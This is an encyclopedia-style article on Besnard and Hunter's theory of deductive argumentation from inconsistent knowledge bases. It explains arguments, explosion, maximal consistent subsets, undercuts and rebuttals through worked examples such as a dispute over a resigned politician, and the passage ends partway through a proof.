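# Defeasible argumentation in classical logic: arguments, counterarguments and warrant

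## Reasoning from inconsistent information with classical logic

Defeasible argumentation in classical logic is a method for drawing conclusions from information that contradicts itself. An argument consists of premises and a claim that follows from them by ordinary deduction. A counterargument uses premises from the same body of information to show that another argument's premises cannot all be true. A claim is accepted if its argument is still undefeated after considering the counterarguments, the replies to them and the replies to those replies. Between 2000 and 2008, the computer scientists Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter developed a detailed theory of this kind. It uses the standard logic taught in introductory textbooks, which makes it easy to state precisely. This choice also creates the theory's first problem, because standard logic allows any claim to be deduced from a contradiction.

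### A politician resigns

Besnard and Hunter (2008), in *Logical Argumentation*, a chapter of their book *Elements of Argumentation*, use a small dispute about a politician called Simon Jones. It has five statements:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| p | Jones is a Member of Parliament. |
| p → ¬q | If he is a Member of Parliament, we need not keep quiet about his private life. |
| r | He has just resigned from the House of Commons. |
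| r → ¬p | If he has just resigned, he is not a Member of Parliament. |
| ¬p → q | If he is not a Member of Parliament, we must keep quiet about his private life. |

Here p stands for "he is a Member of Parliament", q for "we must keep quiet about his private life" and r for "he has resigned". The five formulas make up the knowledge base Δ, the finite set from which all premises come.

An editor who wants to print a story about Jones can appeal to the first two statements, that he is a Member of Parliament and that the private lives of members are open to discussion. A colleague can object that Jones has resigned and so is no longer a member. She can also argue that, since he is now a private citizen, the paper must not print the story.

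The five formulas don't record that the resignation is recent and the membership is old information. Most people will rely on that fact when they feel that the resignation settles the question, and perhaps it does. Besnard and Hunter deliberately treat all the formulas in Δ as equals. They argue that a ranking by reliability can help to resolve conflicts, but that it shifts the difficulty to finding and checking the ranking, and that a source that is reliable on one matter may be unreliable on another.

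### Formulas, entailment and consistency

A formula is either a single letter, which stands for a statement that is true or false, or a longer expression built from letters and connectives. The connectives are ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or", allowing both), → ("if … then") and ↔ ("if and only if"). An assignment of truth values makes each letter true or false, and this determines whether each longer formula is true or false. Lowercase Greek letters such as α and β stand for arbitrary formulas, and capitals such as Φ and Ψ stand for sets of formulas.

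The arrow is the material conditional, which means less than "if" usually does in English. α → β is false when α is true and β is false, and true in every other case, so it is equivalent to ¬α ∨ β. This makes r → ¬p true if Jones never resigned, whether or not he is a Member of Parliament. The conditional also allows no exceptions, since a single case of α without β makes it false. Anyone who accepts both r → ¬p and that Jones is a Member of Parliament must conclude that he did not resign.

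A set of premises Φ entails a formula α, written Φ ⊢ α, when every assignment that makes all of Φ true also makes α true. (Strictly, the symbol means that α can be proved from Φ, but in classical logic the two are equivalent.) For instance, {p, p → ¬q} ⊢ ¬q, because any assignment that makes both premises true must make q false. Besnard and Hunter allow only this kind of inference, so an argument by analogy, from causes or by induction must include the missing step as a further premise.

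A set of formulas Φ is consistent if at least one assignment makes all its members true. Logicians write ⊥ for a formula that is false under every assignment, so Φ is inconsistent exactly when Φ ⊢ ⊥. The Jones knowledge base is inconsistent because it contains p, while r and r → ¬p together entail ¬p. The other two formulas play no part in this conflict. Deleting any one of p, r and r → ¬p leaves four formulas that can all be true together.

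### Explosion

One might hope that a contradiction about Jones's seat in Parliament would do only local damage. In classical logic it does not. Let x be any formula whatever:

1. p is a premise.
2. Therefore p ∨ x, since an "or" statement is true whenever one side of it is.
3. ¬p is also a premise.
4. Therefore x, since one of p and x holds and it is not p.

The same result follows more directly from the definition of entailment. No assignment makes both p and ¬p true, so none makes them both true and x false, and {p, ¬p} ⊢ x holds vacuously. Logicians call this result explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the four-step proof to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, and adds that explosive logic became the orthodoxy only with the mathematical logicians of the late nineteenth century.

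In the Jones example, Δ entails both that the paper must keep quiet and that it need not. It also entails any formula about tomorrow's weather. In Besnard and Hunter's later tutorial, *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments*, the premises that Sid studies logic and that Sid does not study logic together "prove" that Sid is King of France.

The contradiction need not be obvious, either. In another of Besnard and Hunter's examples, René Quiniou says that John Slaney visited St-Malo one day, and Sophie Robin says he did not. A speaker then denies both "if Robin is right, Quiniou is right too" and "if Slaney was there, Robin is right". A material conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the first denial implies that Robin is right and the second implies that she is wrong. Any conclusion therefore follows from the two denials, including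 that the speaker is the Pope.

An inconsistent Δ, taken as a whole, entails every formula, so we learn nothing from the fact that it entails a particular one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stored information often becomes inconsistent through typing errors or because it comes from several sources, and methods for removing the inconsistencies only work to a limited extent because no general algorithm detects logical falsehood. This limit applies to predicate logic, the richer language with variables and "for all". For formulas like those about Jones, a truth table always shows whether they are consistent, though the table doubles in length with each new letter.

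A more basic objection is that cleaning up Δ requires someone to decide whether to remove p or r, which is the question in dispute. Besnard and Hunter expect Δ to hold the views of people who disagree, and even allow single formulas that contradict themselves. Δ may also contain rules that everyone knows to be slightly wrong but that are still worth keeping. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* gives the rule that a water sample taken from the Mediterranean in summer is warmer than 15°C, which fails in bad weather or at a depth of more than 500 metres.

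### Keeping the logic and restricting the premises

Broadly, there are two ways to keep the contradictory information and avoid explosion. One is to adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates these logics with Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. In that theory, electrons orbit without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were also part of the theory, required them to radiate. Physicists did not infer everything from this contradiction. A defender of classical logic can answer that they reasoned classically from one consistent part of the theory at a time.

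Another way to reason from inconsistent information is to keep classical entailment but apply it only to consistent sets of premises. Rescher and Manor (1970) made this precise in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, using the maximal consistent subsets of a set of formulas. These are the consistent subsets to which no further formula of the set can be added without contradiction. A formula is a weak consequence of the set if it follows from at least one of these subsets, and an inevitable consequence if it follows from every one.

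The Jones knowledge base has three maximal consistent subsets, one for each way of breaking the conflict:

| Formula left out | What the other four entail |
|---|---|
| p | He has resigned, he is not a member, and we must keep quiet (r, ¬p, q). |
| r | He is a member, he has not resigned, and we need not keep quiet (p, ¬r, ¬q). |
| r → ¬p | He is a member, he has resigned, and we need not keep quiet (p, r, ¬q). |

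Both q and ¬q are weak consequences, but neither is an inevitable consequence. Rescher and Manor thought that weak consequence is generally too broad and inevitable consequence too narrow, and they spent most of their paper on criteria for preferring some maximal consistent subsets to others.

Argumentation also requires consistent premises but uses smaller sets of them. The argument for ¬q needs only p and p → ¬q, and other formulas matter to it only if they conflict with those two. An argument keeps its premises and claim together, so one can see which part an objection attacks.

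### Monotonic logic, defeasible conclusions

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new information never removes a conclusion. If Δ ⊢ α, then Δ ∪ {β} ⊢ α for any formula β. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* traces this to the definition of entailment. A conclusion must be true under every interpretation that makes the premises true, and an extra premise can only reduce the number of interpretations to check.

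In everyday reasoning, we draw defeasible conclusions, which are conclusions that further information can give us reason to withdraw. For example, when someone strikes a match, we expect it to light, but we drop that expectation if we hear that the match is wet. Hunter (2018), in *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation*, uses this example to illustrate defeasible knowledge, meaning rules that are good enough to act on but have exceptions.

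Many logicians have responded by building non-monotonic logics, whose consequence relation allows new premises to remove conclusions. Besnard and Hunter keep the classical consequence relation. Suppose that Δ at first contains only p and p → ¬q. These entail ¬q, and no consistent subset of Δ contradicts either formula. Now add the other three formulas. The set {p, p → ¬q} still entails ¬q, so the editor's argument remains. But Δ now also supports an argument that p is false, so it is an open question whether the editor may still assert ¬q.

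Hunter describes this as two stages. Constructing arguments is monotonic, since adding formulas to Δ never removes an argument, but evaluating them is non-monotonic, since a new argument can change whether an old one is accepted. In his smallest example, the knowledge base contains only the formula a, and the argument for a has no counterargument. When ¬a is added, the argument for a still exists, but it now has a counterargument and is no longer in the set of arguments that one can safely accept.

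There is some disagreement over whether argumentation in classical logic is "defeasible reasoning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* reserves the term for arguments that are rationally compelling but not deductively valid, and every argument in Besnard and Hunter's theory is deductively valid. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* uses an older distinction between plausible reasoning, which is sound reasoning from uncertain premises, and defeasible reasoning in the narrow sense, which takes rational but fallible steps from premises that may be certain. Argumentation in classical logic is plausible reasoning in this sense, because the only thing that can be wrong with an argument is a premise.

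If the rule "a struck match lights" only allows a fallible inference, it is consistent with a match being both struck and wet, and the wetness merely blocks the inference. Written as a material conditional, the rule is false as soon as one struck match fails to light. Adding a second rule that wet matches do not light when struck makes a knowledge base containing these facts inconsistent. In classical argumentation, arguments conflict only if Δ is inconsistent, so exceptions have to appear as contradictions. This suits a dispute like the one over Jones, where somebody has a fact wrong or out of date, better than it suits rules of thumb.

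### How the theory came about

The word "defeasible" came into the subject from law. In 1949 the philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that meeting the usual conditions for a contract establishes that there is one only as long as nobody proves an exceptional circumstance, such as the insanity of one of the parties. Roderick Chisholm made a similar point about perception. If something looks red, that is a good reason to think it is red, until one learns that the light shining on it is red.

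In 1987 John Pollock turned these observations into a formal system, which Prakken considers arguably the first mature one. In *Justification and Defeat* Pollock distinguishes conclusive reasons, which entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption. He called the considerations that overturn a presumption defeaters. One kind, the rebutting defeater, is a reason for denying the conclusion, and Hunter traces the rebuttals of classical argumentation to Pollock's 1987 paper and his *How to reason defeasibly* of 1992. Pollock would not have been content with a purely deductive version, since he wrote in 1995 that "all interesting reasoning outside mathematics involves defeasible steps."

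*A mathematical treatment of defeasible reasoning and its implementation* (Simari and Loui, 1992) combines Pollock's theory of warrant with David Poole's idea of specificity. Pollock's theory concerns the conclusions that survive all defeat, and Poole's idea is to prefer arguments that rest on more specific information.

Around 1993 two groups, in London and Toulouse, moved to a single deductive logic. According to Prakken, Elvang-Göransson and colleagues built arguments from a possibly inconsistent database, and Benferhat and colleagues added the now standard requirement that the premises be consistent and include nothing superfluous. Under the Toulouse group's simple test, a formula follows if there is an argument for it and none for its negation. The Jones knowledge base therefore yields neither q nor ¬q, since its five formulas support arguments for both.

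In 1995 Phan Minh Dung showed how to evaluate arguments without considering their contents, using only a graph that records which arguments attack which. He found the same patterns of evaluation in several existing non-monotonic logics. Cayrol (1995), in *On the Relation Between Argumentation and Non-Monotonic Coherence-Based Entailment*, was perhaps the first to build such graphs from arguments in classical logic. She proved that, for one kind of attack and one of Dung's rules for accepting arguments, the acceptable sets of arguments correspond one-to-one to the maximal consistent subsets of the knowledge base, which Rescher and Manor had also used.

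Besnard and Hunter presented their theory in a 2000 conference paper, *Towards a Logic-Based Theory of Argumentation*, and a 2001 journal article. Hunter credits the article with a more general kind of counterargument, which can dispute several premises jointly without identifying any one of them as false. In their 2008 book, which gives an extended account, they complain that most earlier logical proposals combine the arguments for and against a claim in a very limited way. The simplest way is to accept a claim only if there is no argument against it. Besnard and Hunter also look for counterarguments to each counterargument, and so on, and arrange the arguments in a tree with the original argument at its root.

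## What counts as an argument

Every node of such a tree is an argument, and Besnard and Hunter use the word in a strict sense. An argument from a knowledge base Δ is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, in which Φ is a set of formulas from Δ, α is a formula, and three conditions hold:

1. Φ is consistent (Φ ⊬ ⊥, where ⊬ means "does not entail").
2. Φ entails α (Φ ⊢ α).
3. No proper subset of Φ entails α.

Φ is the support of the argument and α is its claim. The premises must all come from Δ, but the claim can be any formula. The editor's argument about Simon Jones is ⟨{p, p → ¬q}, ¬q⟩, and its claim, that the paper need not keep quiet, is not among the five formulas in Δ.

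The pair does not include a proof. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* points out that there may be several ways to derive the same claim from the same premises. Two people who derive it differently have still given the same argument.

### What each condition excludes

The consistency condition excludes arguments that work only by explosion. The three conflicting Jones formulas, p, r and r → ¬p, together entail any formula x, such as "the Moon is hollow". No two of them entail x, because any two can be true together even if the Moon is not hollow. The pair ⟨{p, r, r → ¬p}, x⟩ therefore satisfies entailment and minimality and fails only the consistency condition. The argument from the two denials about Robin and Slaney to the conclusion that the speaker was the Pope fails for the same reason.

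The entailment condition excludes arguments with a missing premise. Besnard and Hunter's example is that Chemnitz, a city in Germany, cannot host the Summer Olympics, because it is a small city and only a major city can host them. Let o stand for "Chemnitz can host the Summer Olympics", m for "Chemnitz is a major city" and s for "Chemnitz is a small city". The stated premises, o → m and s, do not entail the claim ¬o, because when o, m and s are all true, both premises are true and the claim is false. Most readers will have supplied the missing premise s → ¬m, "if Chemnitz is a small city, it is not a major city", without noticing. Once it is in the support, ¬o follows, and an opponent can see a third premise to dispute. Finding such unstated premises is a large part of turning ordinary text into formulas.

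The minimality condition excludes irrelevant premises. Suppose that a speaker likes paprika (p), is retiring (r), and must quit his job if he is retiring (r → q). The pair ⟨{r, r → q}, q⟩ is an argument that he must quit. The pair ⟨{p, r, r → q}, q⟩ is not, because the claim follows without the paprika. Besnard and Hunter's reason for the condition is that an argument should show how its claim depends on the reasons given for it. They add that minimality is not absolutely necessary, although some of their results rely on it. There is also a practical reason. Counterarguments target premises, so if p were in the support, one could challenge the argument about retirement by showing that the speaker hates paprika. (Some later systems nevertheless do without minimality and consistency, including the ones that Arieli, Borg and colleagues (2021), in *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation*,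 take as their general case.)

A minimal support need not be the smallest one available. In the Jones example, ¬p ∨ ¬q follows from {p → ¬q} and also from {r, r → ¬p}. Both sets give arguments. The larger one is still minimal because neither r nor r → ¬p entails ¬p ∨ ¬q on its own.

Besnard, Hunter and Woltran (2009) observe in *Encoding deductive argumentation in quantified Boolean formulae* that, to check minimality, it is enough to remove each premise in turn and test whether the rest still entail α. Classical logic is monotonic, so if any smaller subset of Φ entailed α, some subset lacking only one premise would too. A support with ten premises therefore needs only ten checks, although it has 1,023 proper subsets. Finding a support in a large knowledge base is much harder than checking one.

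### Arguments about Simon Jones

The Jones knowledge base supports these arguments, among others:

| Support | Claim | In words |
|---|---|---|
| p, p → ¬q | ¬q | He is a member, so we need not keep quiet. |
| r, r → ¬p | ¬p | He has resigned, so he is not a member. |
| r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q | q | He has resigned, so he is not a member, so we must keep quiet. |
| p, r → ¬p | ¬r | He is a member, so he has not resigned. |
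| p, r | ¬(r → ¬p) | He has resigned and is a member, so the rule linking the two is false. |
| r → ¬p, ¬p → q | r → q | If he has resigned, we must keep quiet. |

The premises p and r conflict only if one also accepts r → ¬p, and the argument's claim is that r → ¬p is false. The argument is therefore not illegitimate just because most people think that Jones cannot be a member after resigning.

Δ has 32 subsets, of which 28 are consistent. Only 20 of these can be the support of an argument, because the other eight each contain a superfluous premise. For instance, no support contains both p and ¬p → q, because p already entails ¬p → q. The 20 supports include the empty set, which supports tautologies (formulas that are true under every assignment, such as p ∨ ¬p).

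There are infinitely many arguments, however, because there is no limit on claims. Amgoud, Besnard and Vesic identify two causes in *Equivalence in logic-based argumentation* (2014). One can rewrite a claim endlessly without changing its meaning, as with p, p ∧ p and p ∧ p ∧ p. One can also weaken it by adding disjuncts with letters that do not occur in Δ, so {p} supports p ∨ x, p ∨ x ∨ y and so on.

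### The refutation test

To prove a claim by refutation, one assumes it is false and derives a contradiction. Besnard and Hunter use this idea to restate the definition: ⟨Φ, α⟩ is an argument exactly when Φ ⊆ Δ and Φ ∪ {¬α} is a minimal inconsistent set. An inconsistent set is minimal if removing any member makes it consistent.

Their statement needs the proviso that ¬α is not already in Φ. Otherwise Φ = {p, ¬p} and α = p would pass the test, because adding ¬p to Φ changes nothing and {p, ¬p} is a minimal inconsistent set. But ⟨{p, ¬p}, p⟩ is not an argument, because its support is inconsistent.

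With the proviso, the proof is short. Suppose first that ⟨Φ, α⟩ is an argument. Then ¬α is not in Φ, since Φ would otherwise entail both α and ¬α. Because Φ entails α, no assignment makes all of Φ and ¬α true, so Φ ∪ {¬α} is inconsistent. Now remove one member:

- If it is ¬α, the set Φ remains, which is consistent by definition.
- If it is a premise φ, the other premises and ¬α remain. If these were inconsistent, the other premises would entail α without φ, and Φ would not be minimal.

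For the converse, suppose that Φ ∪ {¬α} is a minimal inconsistent set, that Φ ⊆ Δ and that ¬α is not in Φ. Removing ¬α leaves Φ, so Φ is consistent. No assignment makes Φ true and α false, so Φ entails α. Removing any premise φ leaves a consistent set, so some assignment makes the other premises true and α false. Those premises therefore do not entail α, and since this holds for each φ, Φ is minimal. ∎

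Take the colleague's argument that the paper must keep quiet, ⟨{r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q}, q⟩. Adding the negated claim gives {r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q, ¬q}. This set is inconsistent, because the first three formulas entail q. It is also minimal, since for each formula there is an assignment that makes the other three true:

| Formula removed | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | true | false | false |
| r → ¬p | true | false | true |
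| ¬p → q | false | false | true |
| ¬q | false | true | true |

The test also implies that removing any formula from a minimal inconsistent subset of Δ leaves the premises of an argument for that formula's negation. In the Jones example, the conflict {p, r, r → ¬p} yields an argument against each of its three formulas: ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩, ⟨{p, r → ¬p}, ¬r⟩ and ⟨{p, r}, ¬(r → ¬p)⟩. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one of these to the others.

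### More conservative arguments

An argument ⟨Φ, α⟩ is more conservative than ⟨Ψ, β⟩ if Φ ⊆ Ψ and β ⊢ α. That is, every premise of the first argument is also a premise of the second, and the first argument's claim follows from the second's.

For example, ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩ is more conservative than ⟨{r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q}, ¬p ∧ q⟩. The first argument concludes only that Jones is not a member, while the second also concludes that the paper must keep quiet. Having fewer premises does not by itself make an argument more conservative. The argument for ¬p has fewer premises than the colleague's argument for q alone, but it is not more conservative, because q does not entail ¬p.

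Adding the longer argument's extra premises to the shorter one's claim often recovers the longer argument, but Besnard and Hunter warn that this can fail, since a claim may leave out part of what the premises contain. For example, ⟨{α ∧ γ}, α⟩ is more conservative than ⟨{α ∧ γ, γ → β}, α ∧ β⟩, but α and γ → β do not entail β, because γ is missing from the claim α.

"More conservative" allows ties, so ⟨{p}, p⟩ and ⟨{p}, p ∧ p⟩ are each more conservative than the other. Besnard and Hunter see no reason to distinguish such pairs. An argument with an empty support and a tautology as its claim is more conservative than every other argument, because the empty set is a subset of every support and every claim entails a tautology.

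There may be no least conservative argument, even when Δ is consistent. For example, let Δ = {α, β, α ↔ β}. Any two of these formulas entail the third, so no argument can use all three, and arguments that use different pairs are not comparable. The order matters for counterarguments because an argument often has many overlapping ones, and the more conservative ones can represent the rest.

### Equivalent arguments

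For Besnard and Hunter, two arguments are equivalent if their supports are logically equivalent and so are their claims. Supports are logically equivalent if the same assignments make all their members true. Any two arguments that are each more conservative than the other are equivalent, but the converse fails, and their example is this pair:

- ⟨{α, β}, α ∧ β⟩
- ⟨{α ∨ β, α ↔ β}, α ∧ β⟩

One argument relies on a report that Ann was at the party and a report that Bob was. Another relies on a report that at least one of them was there and a report that they either both came or both stayed away. Each argument's premises are both true only if Ann and Bob both came. Neither support is a subset of the other, so neither argument is more conservative than the other.

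The theory keeps both arguments because they rely on different entries in Δ. If the person who saw Ann withdraws the report, the argument from α and β disappears, but the other remains. Besnard and Hunter also mention a surgeon whose two distinct arguments for a risky operation would reinforce each other. By the same principle, Besnard and colleagues count equivalent counterarguments separately when these use different entries in the knowledge base.

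Logical equivalence of whole supports is a loose standard, though. In *Similarity Measures between Arguments Revisited*, Amgoud, David and Doder compare {p, p → q} with {q, q → p}, where p stands for "bird" and q for "fly". Both sets are equivalent to p ∧ q, but the first contains the rule that birds fly and the second the rule that everything that flies is a bird.

Amgoud, Besnard and Vesic had already proposed a stricter standard in 2014, under which every premise in one support must have a logically equivalent premise in the other. They distinguish three versions, in which two arguments have identical supports and equivalent claims, matching supports and identical claims, or, most generally, matching supports and equivalent claims. The two rules about birds do not match, so they no longer count as the same. The two sets of reports about Ann and Bob, which the 2008 book treats as equivalent,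 do not match either.

The stricter notion also helps with the infinite number of arguments. One can keep a single argument from each class of equivalent arguments, forming a set that Amgoud and colleagues call a core. They prove that a core gives the same results as the full set, up to equivalence, provided that equivalent arguments attack, and are attacked by, the same arguments. In classical logic one must also leave out claims with letters that do not appear in Δ, and they show that this is safe for one common combination of attack and evaluation rule. The three letters of the Jones example allow 256 claims that differ in meaning, so its 20 supports would then yield at most 5,120 arguments.

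### How the wording of Δ affects the arguments

A knowledge base Δ contains only the formulas explicitly added to it. It is not closed under logical equivalence, so if Δ contains α ∧ β, it need not contain α or β separately. The bases {α, β} and {α ∧ β} are logically equivalent, but the argument for α is ⟨{α}, α⟩ in the first and ⟨{α ∧ β}, α⟩ in the second.

This matters when there is a conflict. If we add ¬β to both bases, nothing in the first contradicts the argument for α, but in the second, ¬β contradicts the argument's only premise. Suppose a file on Jones contains the single entry "Jones is a Member of Parliament and is 52 years old", and someone shows that he is 53. The argument that he is a member now has a counterargument, but it would have had none if a clerk had entered the two facts separately.

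Besnard and Hunter show that an argument remains an argument if its premises and claim are replaced with equivalent formulas, as long as the new premises are in Δ. One can also merge premises into conjunctions. Removing a merged premise removes at least one of the original ones, so the argument stays minimal. But splitting a premise can break minimality. For example, ⟨{α ∧ β}, α⟩ is an argument, but ⟨{α, β}, α⟩ is not, because β is superfluous. The way each formula is written therefore does not matter, but the results do depend on how information is divided into formulas and on which equivalent formulas Δ contains.

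Besnard and Hunter defend this treatment of variants. They consider an argument for α ∨ β that faces seven counterarguments. Each states in a different way that neither α nor β is true, for example as ¬α ∧ ¬β, ¬β ∧ ¬α or ¬(α ∨ β). There are infinitely many such variants in classical logic, but only those in Δ give rise to arguments, and Besnard and Hunter argue that anyone who listed equivalent formulas separately must have had a reason.

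This reply is fair if a person chose the entries with care. It is less convincing if Δ combines several sources, since three newspapers may have reworded the same agency report. It also does not help with Jones's age, where nothing is repeated and the problem is that two facts share one entry.

Repetition matters most for methods that measure how much each counterargument weakens its target. Amgoud, David and Doder give the example of ⟨{¬p}, ¬p⟩, which has the counterarguments ⟨{p}, p⟩, ⟨{p ∧ p}, p⟩ and ⟨{p ∧ q}, p⟩. These three make nearly the same point, so under such a method they together weaken the target more than they should.

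One response is to measure how similar two arguments are, so that an evaluation can discount the overlap. *Measuring Similarity between Logical Arguments* (Amgoud and David, 2018) introduced such measures. A typical one divides the number of shared premises by the number of distinct premises in the two supports, compares the claims in the same way, and takes a weighted average of the two results. With equal weights, ⟨{p ∧ q}, p⟩ and ⟨{p}, p⟩ have a similarity of only 0.5, since they share a claim but no premise.

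The score is low because minimality applies to whole formulas. It removes useless premises but not useless content inside a premise, such as q in p ∧ q when the conclusion is p. Amgoud, David and Doder therefore weaken premises until nothing useless is left, and call the result a concise argument. The concise form of ⟨{p ∧ q}, p⟩ is ⟨{p}, p⟩, and using it raises the similarity to 1. Concise forms are useful for comparing arguments, but they cannot simply replace the originals, because Δ may not contain p on its own, and evidence against q counts against p ∧ q but not against p.

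Under concision, ⟨{p ∧ q}, p ∧ q⟩ and ⟨{p, q}, p ∧ q⟩ are still different arguments, again with a similarity of 0.5. In *Similarity Measures based on Compiled Arguments*, Amgoud and David regard this as a defect. They rewrite each premise as a conjunction of clauses, which are "or" statements made of letters and negated letters, and then treat every clause as a separate premise, which makes the two arguments identical. The 2014 paper, which Amgoud co-wrote, had deliberately distinguished {x, y} from {x ∧ y}.

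Splitting premises can also reveal that one argument contains two. Suppose someone stays at home (r) because it is raining (p) and it is Sunday (q), and the support is {p ∧ q, (p → r) ∧ (q → r)}. Both premises are needed to derive r, so this is an argument for r. Splitting them gives two separate arguments, ⟨{p, p → r}, r⟩ and ⟨{q, q → r}, r⟩. Proof that it is not raining would undermine the original argument but not the separate argument from Sunday.

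Recent work keeps the original definition of an argument but disagrees about how much wording should matter when comparing arguments. Earlier similarity measures gave the same score however the symbols were renamed. *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (David, Delobelle and Mailly, 2026) extends the comparison to predicate logic and deliberately makes it depend on vocabulary, so that "house" is closer to "apartment" than to "banana", a difference that logical form alone cannot show.

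By contrast, Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, try to compare arguments in ordinary text independently of their wording. A language model first separates the premises from the conclusion. Their measure then counts logically equivalent premises as shared and compares the consequences of the conclusions, so "the earth is round" and "the earth is round and blue" are partly similar. On a standard classification task, representations based on this measure did better than several that capture general similarity of meaning. A score of 1 requires the premises to match one by one, as in the 2014 definition. With equal weights, the two arguments about Ann and Bob would score only 0.5, since their claims are identical but none of their premises match.

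## Defeaters, undercuts and rebuttals

The colleague can answer the editor's argument about Simon Jones, ⟨{p, p → ¬q}, ¬q⟩, in two ways. She can argue that he is no longer a member, which contradicts the editor's premise p, or that the paper must keep quiet, which contradicts the editor's claim ¬q. Besnard and Hunter call an objection to premises an undercut and an objection to the claim a rebuttal. Both are special cases of the defeater, a broader kind of counterargument.

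### Four kinds of counterargument

Suppose that ⟨Φ, α⟩ is the argument under attack, and that ⟨Ψ, β⟩ is another argument from the same knowledge base. Then ⟨Ψ, β⟩ is:

- a defeater of ⟨Φ, α⟩ if β ⊢ ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) for some premises φ₁, …, φₙ in Φ
- an undercut if β is ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) for some premises φ₁, …, φₙ in Φ
- a direct undercut if β is equivalent to ¬φ for a single premise φ in Φ
- a rebuttal if β is equivalent to ¬α.

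If a claim β is inconsistent with some of an argument's premises taken together, it is also inconsistent with the full set. A defeater is therefore an argument whose claim is inconsistent with the target's support. The name is a little misleading, since a defeater is only a challenge and may itself be defeated.

The 2008 definition of an undercut requires the claim to be written as a negated conjunction. Later papers accept any equivalent formula, so ¬p ∨ ¬q can replace ¬(p ∧ q). *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation* (2014) traces direct undercuts to papers by Elvang-Gøransson and his co-authors from 1993 and 1995, and the general undercut to Besnard and Hunter's papers from 2000 and 2001.

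The Jones knowledge base contains counterarguments of every kind to the editor's argument:

| Kind | Counterargument | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct undercut | ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩ | He has resigned, so he is not a member. |
| Undercut, not direct | ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬(p ∧ (p → ¬q))⟩ | He has resigned, so your two premises are not both true. |
| Rebuttal | ⟨{r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q}, q⟩ | He has resigned, so he is not a member, so we must keep quiet. |
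| Defeater only | ⟨{r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q}, ¬p ∧ q⟩ | He has resigned, so he is not a member and we must keep quiet. |

The claim ¬p ∧ q contradicts both a premise and the claim of the editor's argument. But it is stronger than either contradiction requires, so the argument for it is neither an undercut nor a rebuttal.

An undercut that disputes several premises jointly is most useful when the objector doesn't know which of them is false. In an example from *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments*, someone argues that a flight is good (g) because it is low-cost (c), it is luxurious (l), and a flight that is both is good (c ∧ l → g). The objection is that the flight cannot be both low-cost and luxurious, written ⟨{¬c ∨ ¬l}, ¬c ∨ ¬l⟩. It does not imply that the flight is expensive or that it is basic. Hunter compares it to an integrity constraint, a database rule that forbids certain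 combinations of entries.

Direct undercuts are enough in one sense, because any argument that has a defeater also has a direct undercut. The target's support Φ and the defeater's support Ψ are inconsistent together, so their union contains a minimal inconsistent set. Since Ψ is consistent, this set must include some premise φ of the target that is not in Ψ. Removing φ from the set leaves the support of an argument for ¬φ.

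For the flight, this gives ⟨{c, ¬c ∨ ¬l}, ¬l⟩, meaning that the flight is low-cost and therefore not luxurious. Here the objector takes c from the argument she is attacking. She could equally well have taken l and concluded that the flight is not low-cost, but the joint undercut doesn't require her to choose between them.

### How the kinds are related

Every undercut is a defeater, because a formula entails itself. Every rebuttal is also a defeater. Since Φ ⊢ α, at least one premise in Φ is false whenever α is false, so ¬α ⊢ ¬⋀Φ, where ⋀Φ is the conjunction of the premises in Φ.

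Undercuts and rebuttals overlap, but neither kind includes the other. An undercut of the editor's argument must have a claim equivalent to ¬p, ¬(p → ¬q) or ¬(p ∧ (p → ¬q)). The colleague's claim q isn't equivalent to any of these, so her rebuttal is not an undercut.

An argument can both undercut and rebut a target ⟨Φ, α⟩ only if α is equivalent to the conjunction of all the premises in Φ. If the argument's claim β is equivalent to both ¬α and the negation of a conjunction of some premises in Φ, then those premises alone entail α, so by minimality they must be all of Φ. For example, ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩ both undercuts and rebuts ⟨{p}, p⟩.

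The author of an undercut may even agree with the claim of the argument she attacks. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* has an example about a dish. Let a stand for "the dish contains garlic" and d for "the dish is good":

- Argument: ⟨{a, a → ¬d}, ¬d⟩. The dish contains garlic, and it is not good if it contains garlic, so it is not good.
- Undercut: ⟨{¬a ∧ ¬d}, ¬a⟩. The dish contains no garlic and is not good, so it contains no garlic.

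The undercut's only premise also yields an argument for ¬d, ⟨{¬a ∧ ¬d}, ¬d⟩. Both speakers think the dish is bad and disagree only about why. So a successful undercut shows that the argument's premises fail to establish the claim, and one still has to check whether other premises do.

Conversely, an argument can have defeaters but no rebuttal. Besnard and Hunter's example is Δ = {α ∧ β, ¬β}. The argument ⟨{α ∧ β}, α⟩ has the defeater ⟨{¬β}, ¬β⟩, since ¬β entails ¬(α ∧ β). But there is no argument for ¬α, because neither formula entails it and the two together are inconsistent, so they cannot form a support. The file entry that recorded Jones's seat and age together is another example.

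The early test from Toulouse instead accepts α here, because there is an argument for α and none for ¬α. This seems right if the entry combined independent facts about Jones's seat and his age, but wrong if it came from a witness who may have confused Jones with somebody else. The formulas do not distinguish these cases. Besnard and Hunter's definition is more cautious because it treats a mistake about any part of a premise as a reason to doubt the whole premise.

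### Denying a conclusion by denying its premises

Someone who rebuts an argument need not mention its premises. Besnard and Hunter nevertheless prove that for every defeater, including every rebuttal, there is a more conservative undercut, meaning one with no extra premises and no stronger claim.

Let ⟨Ψ, β⟩ be a defeater of ⟨Φ, α⟩. Then:

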